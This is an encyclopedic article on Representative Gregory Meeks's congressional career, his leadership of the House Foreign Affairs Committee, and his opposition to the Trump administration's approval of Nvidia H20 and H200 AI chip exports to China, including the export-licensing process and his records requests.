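# Gregory Meeks: Congressional Career, Foreign Affairs Leadership and AI Chip Export Controls

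## From Queens to the leadership of the Foreign Affairs Committee

Gregory Weldon Meeks (born 25 September 1953) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented part of Queens, in New York City, in the US House of Representatives since February 1998. He chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January 2021 to January 2023 and has since been its ranking member, the committee's most senior minority-party member. The committee handles diplomacy, arms sales and export controls, which require government permission before certain goods and technology can leave the country or reach certain buyers. Through his work on export controls, Meeks became a leading House critic of the Trump administration's decisions to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China. Democrats won the House in November 2026, which puts him in line to take back the chair in January 2027.

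### Law, the Assembly and the 1998 election

Meeks comes from East Harlem in Manhattan. He earned a bachelor's degree from Adelphi University in 1975 and a law degree from Howard University in 1978. He has named Thurgood Marshall, the civil rights advocate and first Black Supreme Court justice, as a political model, according to *Gregory W. Meeks*, a profile in the Government Publishing Office's official history of Black members of Congress.

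Meeks began his career in prosecution, working in the Queens district attorney's office from 1978 to 1983 and then in the city's special narcotics prosecutor's office, according to *gregory w meeks*, an entry in Voteview's database of congressional votes. In 1984 and 1985 he was on the staff of a state commission that investigated official misconduct and organised crime. From 1985 to 1992 he was a judge in New York's workers' compensation system, which rules on claims for injuries at work. Voteview lists him as the system's supervising judge from 1985, while GPO places the promotion after his failed run for the city council in 1991. He won a seat in the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature, in 1992 and held it from January 1993 until he moved to Washington.

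Meeks entered Congress through a special election. Floyd Flake, a six-term Democrat and a pastor, left his seat in late 1997 to give more time to church affairs. Flake backed Meeks to replace him and the local party organisation followed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Meeks, Gregory 1953–*. The organisation's support mattered more than a usual endorsement because local party committees choose the nominees in New York special elections, without a primary. The New York Times also endorsed Meeks. Five candidates ran, including two other Democratic officeholders, State Senator Alton Waldon and Assemblywoman Barbara Clark. Meeks campaigned as a "bridge-builder" between the party's liberal and moderate wings. He won 57 percent of the vote on 3 February 1998, according to the GPO, and took the oath two days later.

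No general election since has been close, and Meeks took 97 percent or more in each of the next five. His district, numbered the 6th until 2013 and the 5th since, centres on southeastern Queens, including Jamaica, St. Albans, Laurelton, the Rockaways and John F. Kennedy International Airport. African-American and West Indian American communities make up much of it, with Italian-American and Irish-American neighbourhoods towards the edges.

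Meeks has chaired the Queens County Democratic Party, which helped build his career, since 2019. He succeeded Joseph Crowley, who had lost his House seat to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The chair influences endorsements, judicial nominations and the choice of candidates in special elections. The position also makes Meeks a natural target for the party's left, which has been winning seats in and around Queens ever since.

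### Trade with China and trade agreements

In the House, Meeks joined the banking committee, later renamed Financial Services, and from 1999 the International Relations Committee, later renamed Foreign Affairs, both of which deal with trade. He went on to chair the Financial Services subcommittee on international monetary policy and trade, according to his office's *Full Biography*. He also belonged to the New Democrats, a group of business-friendly House members. Shortly after the 1998 election, he told the New York Times that for African-American communities "the key is now economic", and much of his trade record follows from that belief.

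The vote most relevant to later chip policy came in May 2000, when the House voted 237 to 197 to give China permanent normal trade relations. Chinese goods would face ordinary tariffs without Congress having to renew the arrangement every year. Meeks voted yes, unlike most House Democrats. GPO attributes his vote to the potential for new business in his district, which includes a major international airport.

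Two years later Meeks voted against a law that widened President George W. Bush's authority to negotiate trade agreements. Such laws give the president considerable control because Congress promises to vote on a finished agreement without amending it. Meeks argued that Congress should not yield that power to a president who lacked its strongest confidence. He did not oppose trade agreements in general. In 2005 he was one of only 15 House Democrats to support the Central American Free Trade Agreement, which passed by two votes. In 2015 he was one of 28 who voted to give President Barack Obama similar negotiating authority. His votes in 2002 and 2015 are consistent with both his argument about confidence in the president and party loyalty.

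Meeks has also supported trade adjustment assistance, the federal programme of retraining and income support for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Overall, Meeks has been more supportive of trade deals than most of a party that has mostly been wary of them. The 2000 vote concerned tariffs on ordinary goods rather than technology with military uses, so it would be unfair to call Meeks's later opposition to chip sales a reversal. But the vote makes it hard to attribute that opposition to a general dislike of trade with China.

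### The ethics allegations

Between 2009 and 2013, Meeks faced several allegations about money and donors. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a private watchdog group, put him on its list of the most corrupt members of Congress in 2011 and 2013. It cited press reports that he had bought a house for over $150,000 less than it was worth, had met President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela on a donor's behalf, and had left a private loan off his mandatory financial statements. In July 2010, the New York Daily News reported that the FBI was looking into the $40,000 loan.

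The House Ethics Committee also investigated the loan and closed its inquiry in December 2012 without sanctioning Meeks. No prosecutor brought charges. CREW's lists are an advocacy group's judgement and have no official standing. The 2013 listing came after the Ethics Committee had closed its inquiry. Meeks answered his critics in the Queens Tribune in November 2011 and denied reports that the inquiries would force him out of Congress early. In 2012, when the allegations were well known, he beat a primary challenger and won the general election with 90 percent of the vote.

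### Winning the chair in 2020

A House committee chair comes from the majority party and decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair also hires most of the staff and can usually issue subpoenas, which compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents. The ranking member, who leads the minority on the committee, leads its questioning, hires a smaller staff, offers amendments and negotiates with the chair, but cannot schedule hearings, put a bill on the agenda or issue subpoenas. Custom or law gives both leaders a say in a few areas, including arms sales.

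Seniority usually determines who gets committee leadership posts. David Luchins, a political scientist at Touro University, told the news service JNS that challenges are rare, happening "maybe 10 times in the last 50 years". The interview appears in The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026). Among Democrats, a steering committee recommends a candidate, and then the caucus of all House Democrats votes.

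Meeks won the chair in one of the exceptions to seniority. The previous chair, Eliot Engel of New York, lost his primary in the summer of 2020, and Meeks declared for the post in July. Joaquin Castro of Texas, a younger member with far less time on the committee, and Brad Sherman of California also ran. The steering committee recommended Meeks, and on 3 December 2020 the caucus chose him over Castro by 148 votes to 78. He became the committee's first Black chair. Seniority helped Meeks against Castro, but a strict seniority rule would have favoured Sherman, who had served on the committee longer than Meeks.

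### Chair and ranking member, 2021 to 2026

Meeks chaired the committee during the first two years of Joe Biden's presidency and was a dependable ally. The data journalism site FiveThirtyEight found that he voted with Biden's stated position every time in that Congress. When Kabul fell in August 2021, Meeks called the Taliban's advance "ultimately inevitable" unless the United States had been willing to send tens of thousands more troops for an unknown length of time, which the public did not support. This argument has some merit as a defence of the decision to leave, but it does not answer the complaint that the administration handled the evacuation badly, which Republicans pressed after they took over the committee in 2023. Meeks, by then ranking member, accused them of overlooking Donald Trump's part in the withdrawal, which began with the agreement that Trump's first administration signed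 with the Taliban in 2020.

The committee's main legislative success under Meeks, though less visible, was a State Department authorisation act, which sets the department's policies and structure. Congress passed it in December 2021, the first such act in almost two decades. It passed further ones in December 2022, while Meeks was still chair, and in December 2023, each time as part of the annual defence bill. The Jewish Press quotes Tyler Stapleton of FDD Action, a hawkish foreign policy advocacy group, as saying that Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chair since 2025, failed to reach bipartisan agreement on a new version.

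Meeks has backed military aid to Ukraine throughout the war. As chair, he travelled to Kyiv with Speaker Nancy Pelosi in the spring of 2022, about two months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. As ranking member, he introduced the Ukraine Support Act in April 2025, which combined further aid with sanctions on Russia. He also joined Pelosi's August 2022 tour of Asia, which stopped in Singapore and Malaysia before Taiwan. China responded to the Taiwan visit with large military exercises around the island.

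Meeks has used his position as ranking member most directly on arms sales to Israel. Before the State Department formally notifies Congress of a large arms sale, it shows the proposal to the chairs and ranking members of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees, and any of the four can place a hold by objecting. In September 2026 Meeks placed one on a $2.8 billion sale of 2,000-pound bombs, as did Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee. Meeks said he was concerned about whether Benjamin Netanyahu's government would use the bombs in line with US law and "with appropriate protections for civilians". Holds are a custom, however, and an administration can ignore them, as the State Department did in February 2025 when it sent Congress a package of bombs and missiles for Israel despite Meeks's continuing objection.

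The hold was a partial departure for Meeks. He had joined other Democrats in skipping Netanyahu's speech to Congress in March 2015, but Luchins calls him a "strong friend of Israel", and Stapleton said he had largely let weapons sales go through during the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. Stapleton expects a Democratic House to push Meeks towards a harder line on arms sales and towards votes on sanctions against Israeli officials.

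Luchins also doubts that the post matters much, calling House Foreign Affairs "really quite irrelevant" because the Senate approves treaties and ambassadors and the appropriations committees allocate the money. That is a fair description for much of diplomacy, but less so for export controls, where the committee writes the underlying law.

### The November 2026 election and the next chairmanship

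Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (*Takeaways*, 2026). Meeks easily won re-election, Campbell reported in the local news site Gothamist (*Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*, 2026). With Jerry Nadler and Nydia Velázquez retiring, he becomes the longest-serving member of New York's House delegation.

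Hakeem Jeffries, of neighbouring Brooklyn, won the large new Democratic majority's nomination for speaker by 251 votes to 11, according to *Democrats nominate Jeffries to be House speaker, a historic first* (Green, 2026). The full House votes in January. Seven of the 11 dissenters issued a joint statement that listed Gaza among their causes, and two of the seven, Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier, come from New York City. Dan Schnur, a politics lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, had suggested to JNS in October that committee posts might become a point of dispute as Jeffries courted progressives. But he saw no credible challenger to Meeks, and 11 votes would be far too few to elect one.

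The formal steps to make Meeks chair were still incomplete in early December. On 2 December, the Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz announced in *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (2026) that she would again co-chair the committee, which recommends committee chairs. On 6 December, ABC News' *'This is only the beginning'* (2026) still described Meeks as "set to become" chair, and there was no report of a caucus vote to confirm him.

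A change in party rules could affect how long Meeks remains in the committee's leadership. A panel under Mike Levin of California was due to meet on 4 December to review proposals that include term limits for committee leaders, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). By January Meeks will have led the committee's Democrats for six years, two as chair and four as ranking member. A limit that counted past service might cut his chairmanship short, but one that counted only service from 2027 would not affect it for some time.

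Meeks told ABC News that his first priority is ending the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026. He said the committee would move "immediately from day one" to cut off funding through a war powers resolution, in which Congress directs the president to end hostilities. Trump would probably veto the resolution, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. The Democratic caucus has about 260 members, so Meeks would need around 30 Republicans. He also plans to continue an inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia.

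## How the committee came to oversee AI chip exports

The House Foreign Affairs Committee can investigate a chipmaker because the House gives it jurisdiction over export controls. House Rule X assigns the committee 17 subjects, one of which is "export controls, including nonproliferation of nuclear technology and nuclear hardware". AI chips fall under this heading because they are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications.

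The committee has overseen export controls since January 1975, when the House transferred the subject from its banking committee in a wider reorganisation, according to notes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*. The banking committee had been a reasonable home for it because, after the Second World War, Congress kept export controls mainly to stop foreign demand for scarce American goods from driving up prices at home, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Export Control Act of 1949 added foreign policy and national security as purposes, and the Cold War soon made them the main ones.

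The Senate never made the same transfer, so export controls still belong to its Banking Committee, which assigns them to the subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance. Meeks's natural counterpart on chips is therefore Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's ranking member, rather than the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) keep dual-use licensing with the full committee instead of assigning it to a subcommittee. This leaves it with the chair and the ranking member.

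### From statute to shipment

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated most decisions about exports to the president. It currently does so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). One of the act's stated aims is to restrict exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country".

Earlier export-control laws expired unless Congress renewed them, and it often failed to. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months, presidents kept the system going under emergency powers. ECRA has no expiry date, which gives exporters and officials a firmer legal footing but reduces Congress's leverage. Without a renewal to bargain over, a committee that dislikes how an administration uses the law has to get a new law through both chambers, probably over a veto.

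The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. They include a list of controlled goods, software and technology, with a reason for controlling each item. Whether an exporter needs a licence, the government's permission for a particular sale, depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

BIS also decides how strictly to treat applications. Until January 2026 it applied a "presumption of denial" to applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, and some lawyers regarded this as effectively a ban. On 13 January, after President Trump had approved H200 sales to China, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would instead judge applications case by case. The change did not require a vote in Congress.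 Exporters would have to meet security requirements, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

ECRA requires the president to notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking before changing the regulations and to explain the proposed changes, but neither committee can block them. The law also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets the public comment on new rules and affected parties challenge them in court. Because those checks are largely absent, oversight by the two committees matters more than it would for most federal agencies.

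The H200 policy shows how weak a check the courts may be. The administration attached a 25 percent charge to the sales and collects it as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. ECRA forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. Whether the tariff counts as such a fee is debatable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). But the companies paying it have little reason to sue, since they might lose their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to request company records. The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with the right to sue comes forward, Congress's response may in practice decide whether the arrangement survives.

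Exporters apply for licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750*, the section of the regulations on processing applications, gives BIS nine days for an initial review, in which it can ask for missing information, return an application if no licence is needed, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, but may waive that right for routine types. A department that recommends refusal must cite a legal basis, and BIS treats any department that misses its deadline as having no objection.

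When the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees:

| Stage | Who decides or advises | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 days |
| Outside review | Defense, Energy and State | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary selects | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
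| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
| Final appeal | The president | No limit |

A department that loses at any of the three committee stages has five days to appeal, so an application appealed at every stage reaches the president on day 90, the limit in the regulations. It can take longer because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends negotiating conditions with the exporter or checking that a foreign buyer is genuine.

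The procedure gives the Pentagon and the State Department a real chance to object, but it offers little protection once the president has taken a side. After Trump publicly approved H200 sales, a department that opposed a sale on principle would have had to appeal to him to stop it.

An approved licence covers only the items, parties and uses described in the application. BIS can revoke it without notice, and false statements in the application make the licence void. An exporter facing refusal has 20 days to respond before the decision becomes final, and can appeal afterwards.

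After shipment, officials can inspect goods at their destination to look for diversion, meaning the transfer of a controlled product to a prohibited buyer or country. These inspections depend on inspectors and access abroad, and a chip that has left its declared address is hard to find. Each violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

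Congress has no role in this process. The committee's leaders see proposed large arms sales in advance, but not chip licences. BIS must give Congress 30 days' notice before it licenses certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria, but this requirement does not cover China. The committee may therefore learn of a chip licence for China only after BIS has granted it.

### Meeks and the chip controls before 2025

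Meeks was chair when the Biden administration imposed the controls at the centre of the later dispute. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications, as it announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Nvidia had already disclosed a new licence requirement in a filing that year, and said the government had imposed it because of the risk that the company's products would reach military users in China.

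As chair, Meeks led one of the two committees entitled to advance notice of the October rules, but that does not show whether he thought them too strict, too loose or about right. His perfect record of voting with Biden's stated positions does not show this either, because BIS imposed the controls by regulation, without a House vote.

Meeks introduced his main China bill of the period, the EAGLE Act, in May 2021. It dealt mostly with diplomacy, alliances and foreign assistance. Much of it passed the House in February 2022 as part of the America COMPETES Act, a larger package on competition with China, but the version that became law that August, the CHIPS and Science Act, omitted most of the foreign-policy provisions. The EAGLE Act is good evidence that Meeks saw competition with China as the committee's business well before the H200 dispute, but it is weaker evidence of his views on chip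 exports because they were not its main subject.

### Powers with and without the majority

BIS makes the licensing decisions, so the committee's influence comes from changing the law and questioning the people who apply it. The chair controls most of the tools for both: hearings, markups and subpoenas. Under the committee's rules for 2025 and 2026, hearings and markups normally need a week's public notice.

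The committee can subpoena documents on any matter within its jurisdiction, which for export controls can include a company's documents as well as the government's. The chair must consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena but does not need his agreement. Otherwise, a subpoena requires a majority vote, which the minority cannot win without support from majority members. The committee adopts new rules at the start of each Congress, so these provisions could change in January 2027, although a new majority seldom has much reason to weaken its own chair.

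A ranking member's rights mostly concern how the committee conducts business that the chair has scheduled. He decides which minority staff need access to classified material. The chair needs his agreement or a committee vote to hold a hearing at less than a week's notice. When majority members get extended time to question a witness, the minority gets the same amount.

These rights are useful when the majority calls a relevant witness. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified before the committee about efforts to stop chip smuggling. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked how many H200s the government had approved for sale. Peters told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Democrats could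 question him there only because Republicans had decided to hold the hearing.

ECRA contains an exception to this dependence on the majority. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to make any information obtained under the law or its regulations, including licence applications, available to a congressional committee with jurisdiction "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member". A ranking member can therefore obtain this information without a vote or the chair's consent.

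### The H200 records request

Meeks and Warren used this provision on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. They wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and gave him until 12 January 2026 to provide information on the decision. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), they argued that the law entitled them to licence applications, approvals, any conditions attached and the evidence behind each decision. They also asked Kessler to brief both committees before BIS approved any H200 licence.

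The two demands differed in legal force. The ECRA provision requires Commerce to hand over information it has obtained, but not to explain a policy, give a briefing or delay a licence until Congress has been briefed. Briceno (2025), in *Democrats warn Trump greenlighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, a Fox News report, described the duty more broadly, as an obligation to answer the concerns of ranking members. The provision plainly covers an application from Nvidia, but it may not cover everything else that went into the H200 decision, such as a conversation between the president and his advisers.

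The records did not arrive by the deadline. The next day, BIS announced its new case-by-case policy. On 25 February, the day after Peters testified, Nvidia disclosed that the government had approved sales to China. This was consistent with his testimony, since a company can hold a licence for some time before it sells anything.

Commerce then gave Meeks and Warren information about the first licence approval, nearly two months late according to Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They counted from the date the two lawmakers had chosen, because the provision sets no deadline. It also has no penalty for slow compliance, and a ranking member cannot follow up with a subpoena. Without the request, Commerce might not have released the records, but they arrived too late to influence the approval they described.

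Meeks and Warren said in a joint statement in March 2026 that they were "now more concerned than ever" that the administration was undercutting national security, and called for bipartisan legislation to keep advanced American technology from China. They did not describe the licence. ECRA bars members from disclosing information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest".

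The restriction protects companies' commercial secrets but makes the lawmakers' claim hard to judge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the records showed a troubling customer, a large quantity or weak conditions, or whether Meeks and Warren objected to any sale of H200s. Lifting the restriction requires a decision by the full committee, which Republicans controlled when the records arrived. A Democratic majority under Meeks could lift it in 2027.

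## Meeks's case against selling advanced AI chips to China

Meeks's dispute with the administration over chip sales began five months before the H200 records request, with the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia built for the Chinese market with performance reduced to fit earlier US limits. The Trump administration restricted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, while senior officials were calling high-end AI chips a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China.

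### From the H20 to the remote-access rule

On 28 July Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They argued that bargaining with export controls made the controls less credible and signalled that security rules were negotiable, as Meeks's office reported in *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025). They also said that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had contradicted sworn testimony by Kessler, the head of BIS. The reversal had come days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Citing the New York Times, they said Trump had made the decision during that meeting without consulting the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy.

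About two weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump extended the arrangement to the H200, with a 25 percent share.

Meeks and 13 other House Democrats responded on 18 December by introducing a bill to ban such sales (Roy and Borter, 2025, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*). Meeks then joined Warren in a letter requesting the records, in which they described the H200 approval as part of a pattern. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, BIS had approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia the month before, despite those countries' close ties to China.

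Meeks made a fuller case on 12 January 2026 in a letter to Lutnick with Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the committee's vice ranking member. They wrote that H200 sales would erode the American lead in AI and threaten national security. They called the 25 percent charge "likely illegal" and warned that it gave the government a financial reason to approve too many chips, according to *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from Amo's office.

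BIS announced its new licensing policy the next day. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP combines the number of operations a chip can perform each second with the size of the numbers it works on, while memory bandwidth measures how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory. The H200 and less advanced chips fall below both thresholds. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

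The policy also limits quantity, though generously. Shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau may total up to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

In February Meeks turned to measures other than chip controls. On 12 February Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several technology restrictions on China before an April meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The restrictions covered US sales by the router maker TP-Link, the telecoms companies China Unicom and China Mobile, and Chinese makers of electric trucks. On 23 February Meeks and Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick who had ordered the pauses, how long they would last, whether anyone had assessed the security consequences, and whether senior officials had told BIS staff to ignore China and focus on other countries. Meeks's office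 published the full text of their request in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers* (2026).

The administration later tightened the rules on Chinese companies operating abroad. In May BIS confirmed that chip sales to their foreign subsidiaries still required a licence under a 2023 rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from others' data centres, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule against that practice. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

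The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 570 chips at January's performance ceiling. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

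The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, called it "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Meeks does not appear to have issued a statement on it.

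### Would the chips strengthen China's military?

Meeks's argument about China's military draws on the administration's own words. On the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Meeks and Warren quoted the department's description of chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications". Prosecutors have an incentive to stress the danger of smuggled goods, but the administration can hardly dismiss its own Justice Department's description as partisan.

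Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, supported Meeks's position when he testified before the committee on 14 January. He said H200s would help China in areas including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, precision strikes and biological warfare, according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He did not estimate how much the chips would add to any of them, which is a weakness in the military argument. AI chips can help with almost any heavy computation, so it is easy to list possible uses but hard to measure the actual benefit.

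Nvidia responds that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But the armed forces could still use chips sold to civilian companies, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove barriers between the two. Jim Costa, a California Democrat, said at the hearing that the ban on military use therefore "rings hollow". Pottinger thought the ban would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to enforce, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*.

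### The American lead and Chinese dependence

Meeks and Amo wrote that China cannot make the advanced chips its AI industry needs and therefore relies on weaker American ones. Quoting security experts, they argued that selling it better chips would remove "the one thing holding China back in AI". Huang, by contrast, had told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind".

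Pottinger presented evidence that Chinese developers were much less confident. At a conference at Tsinghua University four days before the hearing, Lin Junyang, an AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that because of China's shortage of computing power, there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent identified production capacity as the main bottleneck. These scientists have some reason to stress shortages because their industry depends on state support, and Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for chipmaking the month before.

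The estimates for domestic chips supported the same conclusion, though. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The 2027 figure is a forecast from early 2026, and Huawei could exceed its plans. China is also trying to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, although McGuire thought that approach was failing.

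A large gap between American and Chinese chips makes each imported chip more valuable to China, which supports Meeks's case. Supporters of the H200 policy argue that the gap also lets the United States sell an older chip while keeping a better one for itself. Some Republicans argue that such sales would make China reliant on American technology and so give Washington some control over China's AI ambitions. Nvidia and its allies in the administration add that revenue from China pays for research in the United States.

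Beijing seems determined to avoid the dependence that Republicans hoped for. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and eventually take the lead. That same month, according to a Reuters report that Nextgov cited, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary. Because Beijing treats foreign chips as a stopgap, it is unlikely to give up its own industry if Washington permits more sales.

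By September 2026 Chinese demand was still weak. According to Roll Call, Nvidia said that the H200 licences granted in May had attracted little interest and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its second-quarter data centre revenue. At that level, the sales can pay for only a small part of Nvidia's research and are so far too small to have created much dependence.

If Chinese companies bought few H200s, the approval did less damage to the American lead in its first months than Meeks had feared. But less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue is still a lot of money, and Beijing could relax its restrictions on buyers while the American policy was still in effect. Low H200 sales also don't show that Chinese companies lost interest in American chips, because they could rent more powerful ones abroad, at least until the November rule.

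### Controls as bargaining chips

Meeks's objection to trading controls for concessions would apply even if a particular chip posed little danger. He and Krishnamoorthi worried that adversaries would learn to expect American restrictions to disappear under pressure from "the right corporate leader". They also worried about allies. Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking equipment that China wants, and Washington has asked both governments to restrict its sale. Those governments have less reason to comply if the United States might trade away its own controls.

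There is a reasonable case for bargaining, since giving up a minor restriction could make the United States safer if China conceded something more important in return. Allowing H20 sales was also a relatively modest concession, because the Biden administration had let Nvidia sell certain chips in China too. In September 2026, White House spokesman Kush Desai accused Democrats of standing by while Biden let critical technology go abroad, and said Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

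The Megaspeed case supports Meeks more than Desai. The Singapore-based company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In November Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump's suggestion is close to what Meeks had warned about since July 2025.

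However, the administration announced the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi, so by then it was evidently willing to risk some friction with Beijing. Bessent, whose remarks about the H20 had angered Meeks, had become a public advocate of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, quoted him on the restrictions: "We just need them enforced."

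The 25 percent charge is a separate problem because it gives the government a direct financial interest in approving sales. The January policy offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, while shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China therefore have to pass through the United States, where the tariff applies. The tariff and the new policy took effect on the same day, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

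This arrangement matters legally because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, opened their own inquiry in November 2026. They called the tariff an apparent attempt to disguise "an unconstitutional export tax", according to Common Dreams' *Top Democrats Launch Congressional Probe Into Trump-Nvidia 'Scheme'* (2026). Meeks told ABC News in December that Nvidia's own general counsel had rejected an earlier version as illegal. Huang says the charge is "a regulation" rather than a revenue share or an agreement. Meeks's warning about incentives is sound in principle, but it has barely been tested because low sales have given the government little money to gain so far.

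### Smuggling and the conditions on sales

At the January hearing, Meeks questioned whether the government could control where H200s went after a sale. He pointed to the Justice Department's December case, in which smugglers had exported or tried to export to China at least $160 million worth of H200 chips and H100s, the previous model. That total does not show how many chips reached Chinese buyers, because it includes attempted exports and the authorities seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia technology. Meeks said he was also "skeptical that the administration will pick the right customers from the start".

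Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, defended the policy, saying that BIS would not approve chips for military users and that "very specific controls" would prevent unauthorised remote access. Under the policy, buyers must screen their own customers and describe their physical security. Exporters must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Laboratories need only test a sample of each shipment.

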